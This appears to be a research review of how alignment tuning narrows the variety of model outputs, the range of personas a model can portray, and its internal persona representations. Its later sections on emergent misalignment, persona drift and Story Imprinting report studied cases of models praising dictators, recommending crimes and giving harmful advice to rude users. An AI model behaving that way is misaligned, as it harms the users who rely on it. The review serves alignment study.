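P(response | prompt) = Σ R(meaning | prompt) × Q(response | prompt, meaning)

Ordinary SFT changes both R and Q, so a narrow dataset can teach the model to say the same few things even when its developers only wanted it to say things more helpfully. Annotation-anchored training aims to preserve the R learned in pretraining and change only Q.

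To do this, the researchers place short annotations before each pretraining document, listing details such as its topic, the main action and the people in it. During SFT, every response also comes with annotations, but the model isn't trained to predict them. At inference, the model first generates annotations, with roughly the variety it learned in pretraining, and then writes a response that fits them.

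A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model on the story test. The best models lost only a sixth as much diversity as those trained with ordinary SFT, and larger models did better, reversing the usual trend. Developers can't apply the full method to an existing assistant, because it requires a base model that has learned to write annotations. The result suggests that much of the diversity lost in SFT is lost when the model chooses what to say. If SFT also reduces variety in the choice of who is speaking, annotations that describe the speaker might protect personas too, but Springer and colleagues did not test this.

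### What the diversity scores miss

Most of these gains are in the number of distinct answers or in how much their meanings differ. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that such measures can overstate recovery. It examines the emotional arcs of stories and the types of opening they use, which these measures tend to miss. Variety in both collapsed even in models trained to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the reward contains hidden preferences for certain arcs and openings, which training exploits and amplifies.

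MoDA is especially vulnerable to this problem because its training rewards distance in meaning, so the model may have learned to vary whatever the measure detects. Springer and colleagues' story test is less vulnerable because its eight labels include narrative structure. The human ratings of Verbalized Sampling also help, but for stories they rose only from 2.74 to 3.06 on the four-point scale, much less than for jokes.

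## Whether tuned models can still portray different people

The variety scores in the previous section mostly describe what models write when nobody asks for a persona. However, researchers who pilot surveys with language models describe a person in the prompt, such as a retired farmer or a first-year student, and have the model answer as that person. Their results therefore depend on the range of people the model can portray when asked.

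Such a simulation can go wrong in several ways. The model's answers may barely change with the description. They may change, but be the same for everyone who fits it. Or the simulated groups may differ in ways that real groups don't. Researchers therefore measure a model's responsiveness to persona prompts, the variety within a population it simulates, and its fidelity to real people.

Suppose 60% of older people and 50% of younger people would say yes to a question. A model that answers yes for every older person and no for every younger one is very responsive to age and ranks the groups correctly, but it erases all disagreement within each group. If the model instead gives 50% for the older group and 60% for the younger, it keeps the disagreement within the groups and the size of the gap between them, but reverses their order.

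### How strongly a persona changes an answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured responsiveness in seven pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model the same two-option question twice, changing one attribute of the persona, for example from high to low risk tolerance. They tested 57 attributes, from age and gender to sleep quality, on questions about opinions, everyday decisions and social judgments.

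The persona effect is the difference in log odds between the two prompts:

effect = ln[P(A)/P(B)] for one persona − ln[P(A)/P(B)] for the other

If a model chooses option A 60% of the time for one persona and 50% for the other, the effect is ln(1.5) − ln(1), or about 0.41.

The average effect after tuning ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the pair. If two personas started at 60% and 50%, and the second stayed at 50%, the first would move to 58% at the lower ratio and 88% at the higher one. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened gender effects on all three question types. Effects generally kept their direction.

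These results are evidence against a uniform loss in the range of personas that prompts can elicit. If tuning pulled every persona towards the Assistant by the same proportion, all the effects would shrink by a similar factor. In Olmo 3, most of them grew, even though the same branch of training removed about two-thirds of the semantic variety in the model's default answers.

Some of the growth in persona effects may only reflect increased confidence. Halving the temperature doubles every log odds, and therefore every persona effect, without teaching the model anything new about people. To check whether tuning does more than this, Zhou and colleagues fitted one multiplier for all the persona effects, then a separate multiplier for each combination, and compared their predictions on 45 new questions. Separate multipliers predicted better in six of the seven pairs, and the advantage was statistically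 robust in Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5. In those models at least, tuning changed which attributes matter as well as how much personas matter overall. The improvement in prediction was modest, though, with separate multipliers reducing the typical error by about 4% in Olmo 3.

In Olmo 3, SFT seems to have rearranged the model's reactions to personas, while DPO seems to have mostly intensified them. Scaling the effects by a single multiplier removed only 3% of the squared error from assuming no change for SFT, but 73% for DPO. The effects grew by a factor of about 1.8 under DPO.

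A single attribute is an easy test because the prompt contains nothing else about the person. When Zhou and colleagues changed one trait inside a full profile, its effect fell to between 2% and 10% of its size in isolation in the base models, and to between 9% and 13% in the three tuned models for which they give figures. Long descriptions evidently weaken each attribute's effect, but tuning does not appear to be the cause. The experiment could not show whether the other traits outweighed the changed one or the length of the profile diluted its effect.

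### Variety within a simulated population

A model can be easy to steer toward a persona because it exaggerates that persona. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, now outdated, was easier to steer than the other models in the study but portrayed each persona more narrowly. RLHF and similar tuning also reduced the range of views and topics in each persona's writing. All the models had more trouble portraying people whose opinions are unusual for their group, possibly because the models overgeneralised from the demographic description.

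In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whole populations of simulated people. They combined 26 attributes, such as age, country, political ideology and hobbies, into 1,144 personas and had eight tuned models answer as each one. The main test was a personality questionnaire that measures five broad traits, such as extraversion, using 44 items rated on a five-point scale. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

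A person's answers to the 44 items form a point in a 44-dimensional space, so a population forms a cloud of points. Xiao and colleagues describe the cloud by its coverage, uniformity and complexity.

Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person close to them. A simulated person counts as close if it is no farther away than the real person's k-th nearest human neighbour, where k is fixed.

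They measure uniformity with the Hopkins statistic, which compares how far random locations are from the nearest simulated person with how far simulated people are from their nearest neighbours. A randomly scattered population scores about 0.5. A clustered population's score approaches 1, because simulated people are close together while most random locations are far from anyone.

Complexity estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours along a line but quadruples it on a plane. Complexity can reveal when answers vary in only one direction, which coverage can miss because a single line can pass through most of the human spheres. In the paper's illustration, a line reaches a coverage of 0.89.

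| Population | Coverage | Uniformity (Hopkins) | Complexity | Trait fidelity | Gap between high and low personas (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

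No model resembled the human population on all of these measures. For 80% of the real people, Qwen3-4B produced a simulated person with similar answers, but its answers varied in only about half as many directions as real people's. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, had very complex and evenly spread answers, but almost none of them fell where real people's answers do. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to close the gaps.

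The researchers assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each trait. The last two columns compare those levels with the personas' questionnaire scores. Trait fidelity is the rank correlation between level and score. The gap is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the high and low personas divided by the spread of scores within those groups. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap above 6, while personality researchers already call a d of 2 huge.

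That comparison overstates the exaggeration, because the human figures come from ordinary group differences, whereas these personas were designed to be high or low on the trait. Sorting real people into thirds by their score on a normally distributed trait would give a d of about 4.1 between the top and bottom thirds. Qwen3-4B's gap is about that size, but Qwen3-32B's is more than three times as large, so its simulated people at the same trait level are far too alike, the levels are far too distant, or both.

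The three-level labels may also encourage clustering, since real people don't fall neatly into low, neutral and high levels. But Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clusters when it received the profiles of the 2,058 survey participants instead of the invented personas.

How much a population collapses depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B, another role-play model, chose the middle option in 84% of its answers to the personality questionnaire, yet its answers to 131 moral scenarios were the most varied of any model. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality, but in 17 of the moral scenarios it gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas. A persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in moral answers in any model. This fits the weak effect of single traits inside full profiles.

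The models also wrote three self-introductions for each persona. On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender, but only 23% mentioned social class. Xiao and colleagues computed the intraclass correlation (ICC), here the share of variance in linguistic features that lies between personas. Qwen3-4B had the highest ICC, at 0.51, but its introductions followed rigid templates. MiniMax-M2-Her had an ICC of 0.17, so 83% of its variation came from differences among introductions by the same persona. Much of the apparent variety among personas in a single sample may therefore be noise.

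These results don't isolate the effect of alignment tuning, because all eight models had already been through it. The study's before-and-after comparisons start with tuned models and measure the effect of extra role-play training. That training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.64 to 0.56. A related version of Qwen3-32B that also went through reinforcement learning had coverage of 0.38. Xiao and colleagues left out base models because they can't reliably follow a persona instruction, which would make any difference hard to interpret.

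*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) compared aligned and non-aligned models, using similarity judgments about animals and politicians to estimate the probability that a simulated population holds more than one concept of the same thing. The probability was lower for aligned models (a regression coefficient of −0.079), but only a few of the non-aligned models reached the human level. This suggests that tuning makes simulated populations more uniform, but also that many were too uniform to begin with.

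### Whether the simulated groups match real ones

Zhou and colleagues also tested their models against opinion surveys from the United States. In half of the respondents, they found 141 clear differences between groups, such as people of different marital status. The other half differed in the same direction in 95% of these cases. Tuned models got the direction right in 57% to 70% of cases and base models in 54% to 70%, where guessing would be right half the time. Only Llama-3.1 changed significantly with tuning, and it improved. Tuning therefore did not cause the models' poor accuracy in predicting the direction of group differences.

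The tuned model always responded more to personas, but in six of eight comparisons its probabilities matched human answers less well than the untuned model's. Recalibrating each model with a single temperature removed nearly all of this disadvantage, because the tuned models had mainly been too confident about each group. Even after recalibration, the tuned models closed only 12% to 29% of the gap between a 50:50 guess and a perfect match.

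A larger change in a model's answers is not necessarily a more accurate one. This also helps explain why tuned models can respond more to personas even though Sorensen and colleagues often found them worse at predicting one person's opinions from a few examples.

A broader test comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, including surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The model has to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. Its score is

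S = 100 × (1 − distance of the prediction / average distance of an even split)

where distance is half the sum of the absolute differences from the human percentages. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predictions no better than an even split score 0 on average.

The score penalises overconfidence mainly where people disagree. If people divide 90 to 10 on one yes-or-no question and 60 to 40 on another, a model that puts 100% on the majority answer both times is off by 10 percentage points on the first and 40 on the second. An even split would be off by 40 and 10 points, an average of 25. Relative to that average, the model scores 60 on the first question and −60 on the second.

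Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models, grouping questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly divided. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with a strong consensus, and the benefit declined almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942). It reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 and was negative above that. On a question with two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so tuning lowered scores on such questions only when opinion was more evenly divided than that.

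Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect came from narrower predictions. Tuning directly raised scores by 6.46 points, probably by improving instruction-following, and indirectly lowered them by 1.74 points by reducing the entropy of the models' predictions, so scores improved overall. The best of the 45 models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, though newer models have long since replaced it.

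The base and tuned models performed slightly different tasks, however. Hu and colleagues took the base models' token probabilities as their predictions, but asked the tuned models to write down percentages, because tuned models did much worse when judged by their token probabilities. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes emulating a population by sampling answers from estimating the distribution of its answers. With US states, Claude 4 Sonnet could estimate the distribution but could not emulate the population. The benefit on consensus questions is therefore stronger evidence that tuned models know about people than that they can portray them.

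Tuned models had particular trouble simulating some groups and traits. When Hu and colleagues asked five leading tuned models to simulate a specific group instead of the general population, scores fell by 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. They had chosen questions on which groups differ strongly, so these losses are probably near the upper end of what to expect. On datasets about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracy theories, even the best models often did worse than a prediction that split responses evenly among the options. Training towards approved behaviour is a plausible reason, but these results don't include a comparison with base models.

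### Predicting people who bluff and retaliate

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether base or tuned models better predict human decisions. They compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families on 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model received the rules, the participant's role and the history of the game. The better predictor in each pair was the model whose probabilities for choices such as "accept" correlated more strongly with people's actual decisions.

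| Setting | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, from the second round | 82 | 4 |

Base models won the comparisons on multi-round games by nearly 10 to 1. The chat format was not the reason, because they still won by about 5 to 1 whether both models received plain text or both received the tuned model's chat format. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base models' median advantage in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation, but only 0.11 in the matrix games.

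Tuned models predicted the first round of bargaining better than base models did, before the players had a history with each other, so the game itself did not cause the base models' advantage. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning gives models a normative bias, so that they predict behaviour that people approve of or that theory recommends. In one-shot games, tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and real choices were also fairly close to it. Over several rounds, people bluff, reward cooperation and punish unfair offers, and the theory describes their behaviour less well.

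*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) suggests another reason history might help base models more. If a base model is a mixture of personas, a record of several rounds gives it a lot of information about one player. The paper argues that a tuned model is no longer a simple mixture, because it also follows explicit or implicit instructions in each turn.

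Asking for a persona did not remove the base models' advantage. In bargaining and negotiation, Shapira and colleagues told the models to act as a naive, expert, fair-minded, selfish or emotional player, and base models won 94% to 96% of the comparisons under each description. This suggests a limit on what prompts can recover, but the evidence is not very strong. Real participants are a mixture of such people, so a single label for all of them was unlikely to fit. Overconfidence may also contribute to the gap, since probabilities pushed close to 0% or 100% can correlate less with real decisions. Recalibration might therefore narrow the gap, as it did for the surveys.

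The tuned models succeeded in one-shot games and lotteries, so a general loss of ability is unlikely. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning changes which patterns of behaviour a model expresses but leaves its underlying knowledge in place. Their participants played against language models, mostly without knowing it, so the results might differ somewhat when two people play each other.

### Advice that nearly always reassures

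Bluffing and retaliation matter mainly to people who run simulations, but a similar narrowing affects ordinary users who ask for advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to 1,280 situations that people described on Reddit. It uses "persona" to mean the approach of a single reply, which is narrower than a persistent character. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, both in a way that helps the person face the situation and decide for themselves. An Enabler also comforts and a Doomer also challenges, but neither helps the person do this. A Technician gives neutral, practical help.

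GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro acted as Healers in 91.3% to 99.8% of their replies, compared with 46.2% of the human replies. The effective number of personas was 1.01 to 1.45 for the models and 3.87 for the humans. The human replies came from many authors, though, and one person who answered all 1,280 posts would probably also have a favourite approach. Every model was also less varied than the humans in all 14 kinds of situation, including those in which people often want a blunt answer, which is a stronger sign of a problem.

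In Olmo 3, the share of Healer replies rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, then fell slightly to 74.0% in the final model. The rise in Healer replies appeared with each of three judge models, but a decline in overall variety appeared with only one of them.

These figures describe the tuned Olmo 3's default behavior. To see what it could do with guidance, Kumar and colleagues told it which approach the human reply had taken, but let it write its own advice. In situations that called for a challenge, this guidance roughly tripled the chance that at least one of six replies challenged the person constructively, but only to about 22%.

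Training on human replies restored the variety of personas but made the advice worse. The effective number of personas rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, about the human level. But when the human reply had the Stoic persona, 57% to 68% of the trained models' replies had the Doomer persona. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked these models above the default model only 23% to 26% of the time, whether they considered what the person would want now or what would help in the longer term. They also rated the trained models' replies as less truthful and more harmful.

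A different method did better. The researchers had the model write its own replies with guidance from the human ones, trained it on those closest to the human approach, and then used reinforcement learning to improve quality. A second group of 159 raters ranked the result above the default model 56% of the time for longer-term help and about half the time for immediate preference, although they still saw slightly more potential for harm in it. The imitation models had copied the tone and faults of Reddit replies along with their range, so their poor ratings don't mean that variety necessarily makes advice worse.

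Part of the difficulty may be that the tuned model's internal state indicates the right approach but the model doesn't use it. A simple classifier that read this internal state before the model replied could identify which of three constructive approaches fitted with 65% accuracy, averaged across the approaches, while the model's replies matched only 31% of the time. However, a classifier that saw only the representations of the input words reached 60%, so the information may be in the situation's wording without the model using it.

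### Stronger personas and narrower groups

Tuned models can respond more to personas and still simulate narrower groups, because the variance in a population's answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + average variance within groups

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size say yes. If tuning multiplies the log odds by five, which is near the top of the range Zhou and colleagues found, those shares become about 88% and 12%.

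| | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| After tuning | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.250 |

The population as a whole still divides evenly, and the persona effect is five times as large. But more than half of the disagreement within each group has disappeared, and members of different groups are much easier to tell apart than they should be.

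Tuning most consistently reduces the variety among people who share a description. Tuned models make lower-entropy predictions on the benchmark by Hu and colleagues and are overconfident in the surveys, and both results point to this loss. The distance between personas, however, often grows. Tuning also seems to make some behaviours harder to bring out even on request, especially retaliation, bluffing and constructive criticism, but the evidence comes from a few kinds of game and one study of advice.

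## Persona representations inside models before and after tuning

A tuned model that plays a bluffing negotiator badly may no longer represent such a person, or it may still represent one but not act on it. Researchers often can't tell which from the model's text alone, so they also look inside the network. They have found that some features that distinguish characters form long before tuning and still work afterwards. It is harder to establish whether whole personas also survive.

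### Activations, directions and steering

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a mid-sized model the list may contain 5,120 numbers, which define a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as politeness.

To find the direction for a trait, researchers usually have the model write some replies that show the trait and others that don't. They average the activations over each set and subtract the second average from the first. If a model had only two activations per token, and these averaged (5, 2) in polite replies and (1, 2) in rude ones, its politeness direction would be the difference, (4, 0). Researchers call such a direction a persona vector, although it normally represents a single trait.

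Researchers can then measure a reply's projection, which is how far its activations lie along the direction. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it generates text. In the toy model, adding half the politeness direction would move a typical rude reply from (1, 2) to (3, 2). If steering makes the text more polite, the direction influences behaviour rather than merely correlating with it.

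### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped the characters that the tuned models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They gave each model 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five prompts per role, and asked the same 240 questions in each role, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. They used a judge model to discard replies that did not take on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get the role vectors.

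The researchers then used principal component analysis on the role vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance, depending on the model. Those numbers are small, but each role vector averages up to 1,200 replies, which removes most of the variation within a role. The study also has no matching figure for base models playing the roles themselves, so it can't show whether tuning reduced the number of components.

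The first component had much the same meaning in all three models. Bards and ghosts were near one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near the other. The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from the most extreme role at the evaluator end, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine components. By the third component, the meaning of the direction differed between models.

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average role vector. The first component, which they computed from role vectors alone, points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model. This suggests that the axis captures more than whether a reply was written under a role-play instruction.

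Steering away from the Assistant persona made the models more likely to adopt a role fully. Asked where it came from while in the role of an economist, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it replied that it was born in São Paulo. Strong steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. At least some of a tuned model's resistance to adopting other personas therefore comes from its tendency toward the Assistant persona, not from the absence of those other personas.

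To find out whether the components existed before tuning, the researchers ran the tuned Gemma's role-play replies through its base version and recorded the activations. The resulting components were nearly identical, so the base model evidently distinguishes these characters in much the same way when it processes their replies. But because the tuned model wrote every reply, the comparison can't show which characters the base model would itself produce, or how varied they would be.

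In a second test, Lu and colleagues had the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B complete openings such as "My job is to" while steering them along the axis taken from the tuned versions. When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis is mainly associated with helpful human characters after pretraining and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during tuning.

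### Persona drift and activation capping

The Assistant's position on the axis can shift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it, which the researchers call persona drift, when users talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

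The latest user message affected the model's position on the axis more than its previous position did, so the movement was less gradual than "drift" suggests. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual range.

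Coding may not keep a model in its Assistant persona for as long as these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding-agent sessions, covers 23 models from 10 organisations and finds drift in several model families. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves.

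A reply's distance from the Assistant persona roughly predicts how harmful the model's next answer will be. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. Replies further from the Assistant tended to precede more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. However, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

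To hold models in place, the researchers developed activation capping, which sets a minimum projection τ on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and h·v is the projection. If the minimum is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 7, nothing changes.

The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that assigned the models personas likely to comply with harmful requests, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence barely fell, and some rose slightly. In a replayed conversation with a simulated user in distress, the uncapped Llama endorsed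 the user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped one treated it as a sign of danger and suggested contact with other people.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the layers and the minimum based on performance on the same tests, so the trade-off might be somewhat worse on new ones. Capping could also easily reduce the range of characters the model can be prompted to play, because it keeps activations away from the region where most of the 275 roles lie. None of the four capability tests measures that range.

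Training can also change behaviour in ways that don't depend on the axis. In *Social Priors* (2026), fine-tuning with different descriptions of AI users moved Qwen3-32B away from the Assistant, but capping did not undo the beliefs the model had learned to endorse. The axis also varies by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that the axes for other languages align only partly with the English one. Steering against a language's own axis produced more harmful assistance than steering against the English axis.

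### Trait directions from early pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, had base models write the text themselves. They looked for directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the prompts described a character called Alex, who might intend to cause harm, and then put Alex in a situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet.

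Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humor remained weak until the end. They may have formed earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Directions from base checkpoints also steered the final tuned model in its ordinary chat format. The effects were modest in absolute terms. In one test on base models, steering raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 on a 100-point scale.

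Tuning changed how strongly the directions worked. SFT weakened only the impolite direction. DPO weakened the evil and sycophantic ones, and RLVR weakened them only slightly further. However, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost most of its default variety during SFT. The two results are compatible if imitating a narrow set of answers makes a model repetitive but no harder to steer towards malice. DPO is more likely to make a model harder to steer because it explicitly marks some answers as worse.

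A replication on another model, Apertus-8B, found less suppression overall, but evil directions from before the 13-trillion-token mark in pretraining had almost no effect on the tuned model. A direction from early in pretraining therefore won't necessarily still work after tuning.

Four traits is also a small sample. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two tuned models. They classed a trait as natural if the model already expressed it strongly, steerable if steering brought it out, and intractable if neither was true. Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable and 1 intractable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had 29, 18 and 5. Its counts exclude evil, because the model refused to write the examples the method needs. Zeng and colleagues then took an evil direction from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b and it worked in the original model,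 so failing to find a direction is poor evidence that the trait is gone.

### Emergent misalignment

If unwanted personas survive tuning, further training could bring one back by accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, which changed what the code implied about its author.

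Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

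The same effect appeared when researchers rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for giving bad advice. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or a character called AntiGPT. A reward is only a number and gives the model no example of a villain to imitate, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had.

The misaligned models' behaviour, however, reflected a mix of features rather than a single villain persona. Several of the other influential features concerned sarcasm, different training sets activated different combinations of features, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched a single feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) likewise found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and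 the Assistant's identity.

Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on 120 examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. So few examples would hardly be enough to rebuild a destroyed Assistant persona, so they probably strengthened one that was still there. But the unwanted persona can also survive retraining. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), 10,000 examples of good behaviour brought GPT-4o's misalignment on ordinary questions close to zero, but prompts resembling the original coding data still occasionally produced misaligned answers.

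### Which stage installed the structure

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before the harmful training begins. The model processed the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The words of the reply were identical, so any difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. Four unrelated subjects, including code, yielded largely the same small set of directions, or subspace.

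| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, with a random subspace removed instead | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the subspace added at increasing strength | Up to 45.4% |

The subspace seems necessary for misalignment to develop in this model, but the model can still express misalignment without it. Removing the subspace after the harmful training eliminated just over a third of the misalignment. Removing it during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, and Nadaf concedes that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent any character.

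Nadaf also admits that the study can't show which stage of training produced the structure. "Pre-existing" means only that it was there before the harmful fine-tuning. The subspace came from a model that had already undergone alignment tuning, and it overlaps considerably with the Assistant direction (a cosine of 0.565). Pretraining may have created it, or alignment tuning may have built or sharpened it. Repeating the extraction on the base model would help distinguish these possibilities, but Nadaf did not do this.

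Other work gives some support to the view that these representations originate in pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, moved a misalignment direction into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source. This made 2.83% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, a clear but small difference. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn to confine misbehavior to the training topic, but that general misalignment fits the harmful data better and has more influence on how a model handles pretraining text.

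Training on insecure code causes misalignment less reliably than the early results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study that found none in Qwen3-32B. Drake and Eberstadt saw misalignment in 3.4% of answers when they trained a small set of added parameters on such code, but in only 0.3% when they trained the whole model. In Nadaf's experiments, the security-course version of the code produced at least as much misalignment as the plain version, so that model's answers did not show the contrast that made the author explanation attractive.

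### Damage to the personas themselves

Most explanations of emergent misalignment assume that harmful training changes how strongly a model expresses each character but leaves the characters intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suspected that it also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had four tuned models answer 30 moral questions as 100 different personas, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, and used fine-tuning on secure code as a control.

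After the harmful training, the answers became less finely graded. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, while the control reached 48%. The same persona's answers to the same question also became less consistent. This was mostly an effect of fine-tuning in general, since the measure of consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. None of the models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

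Costa and Vicente then examined the activations of Qwen3-235B under 1,000 persona prompts. At the final layer, the activations varied along about 10% fewer effective directions after training than before, a drop around 7 percentage points larger than in the control. If every persona had moved towards villainy by the same amount, the number of effective directions would not have changed. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the difference from the control was only half a percentage point, and each condition had a single training run. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that training can make personas less distinct from one another as well as change the default one.

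### What characters share

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that teaching a model about one character can change others, which would not happen if the model were a mixture of separate personas. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for help. In 100 of the stories, a helpful person gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After this training, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. When the training stories were all harmless, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

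The Assistant picked up more habits from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, and a system prompt that made the model unhelpful reversed this pattern. It also copied more from characters who had attended elite universities than from otherwise identical characters who had not. The researchers call this the affinity effect and also found it in fine-tuned base models.

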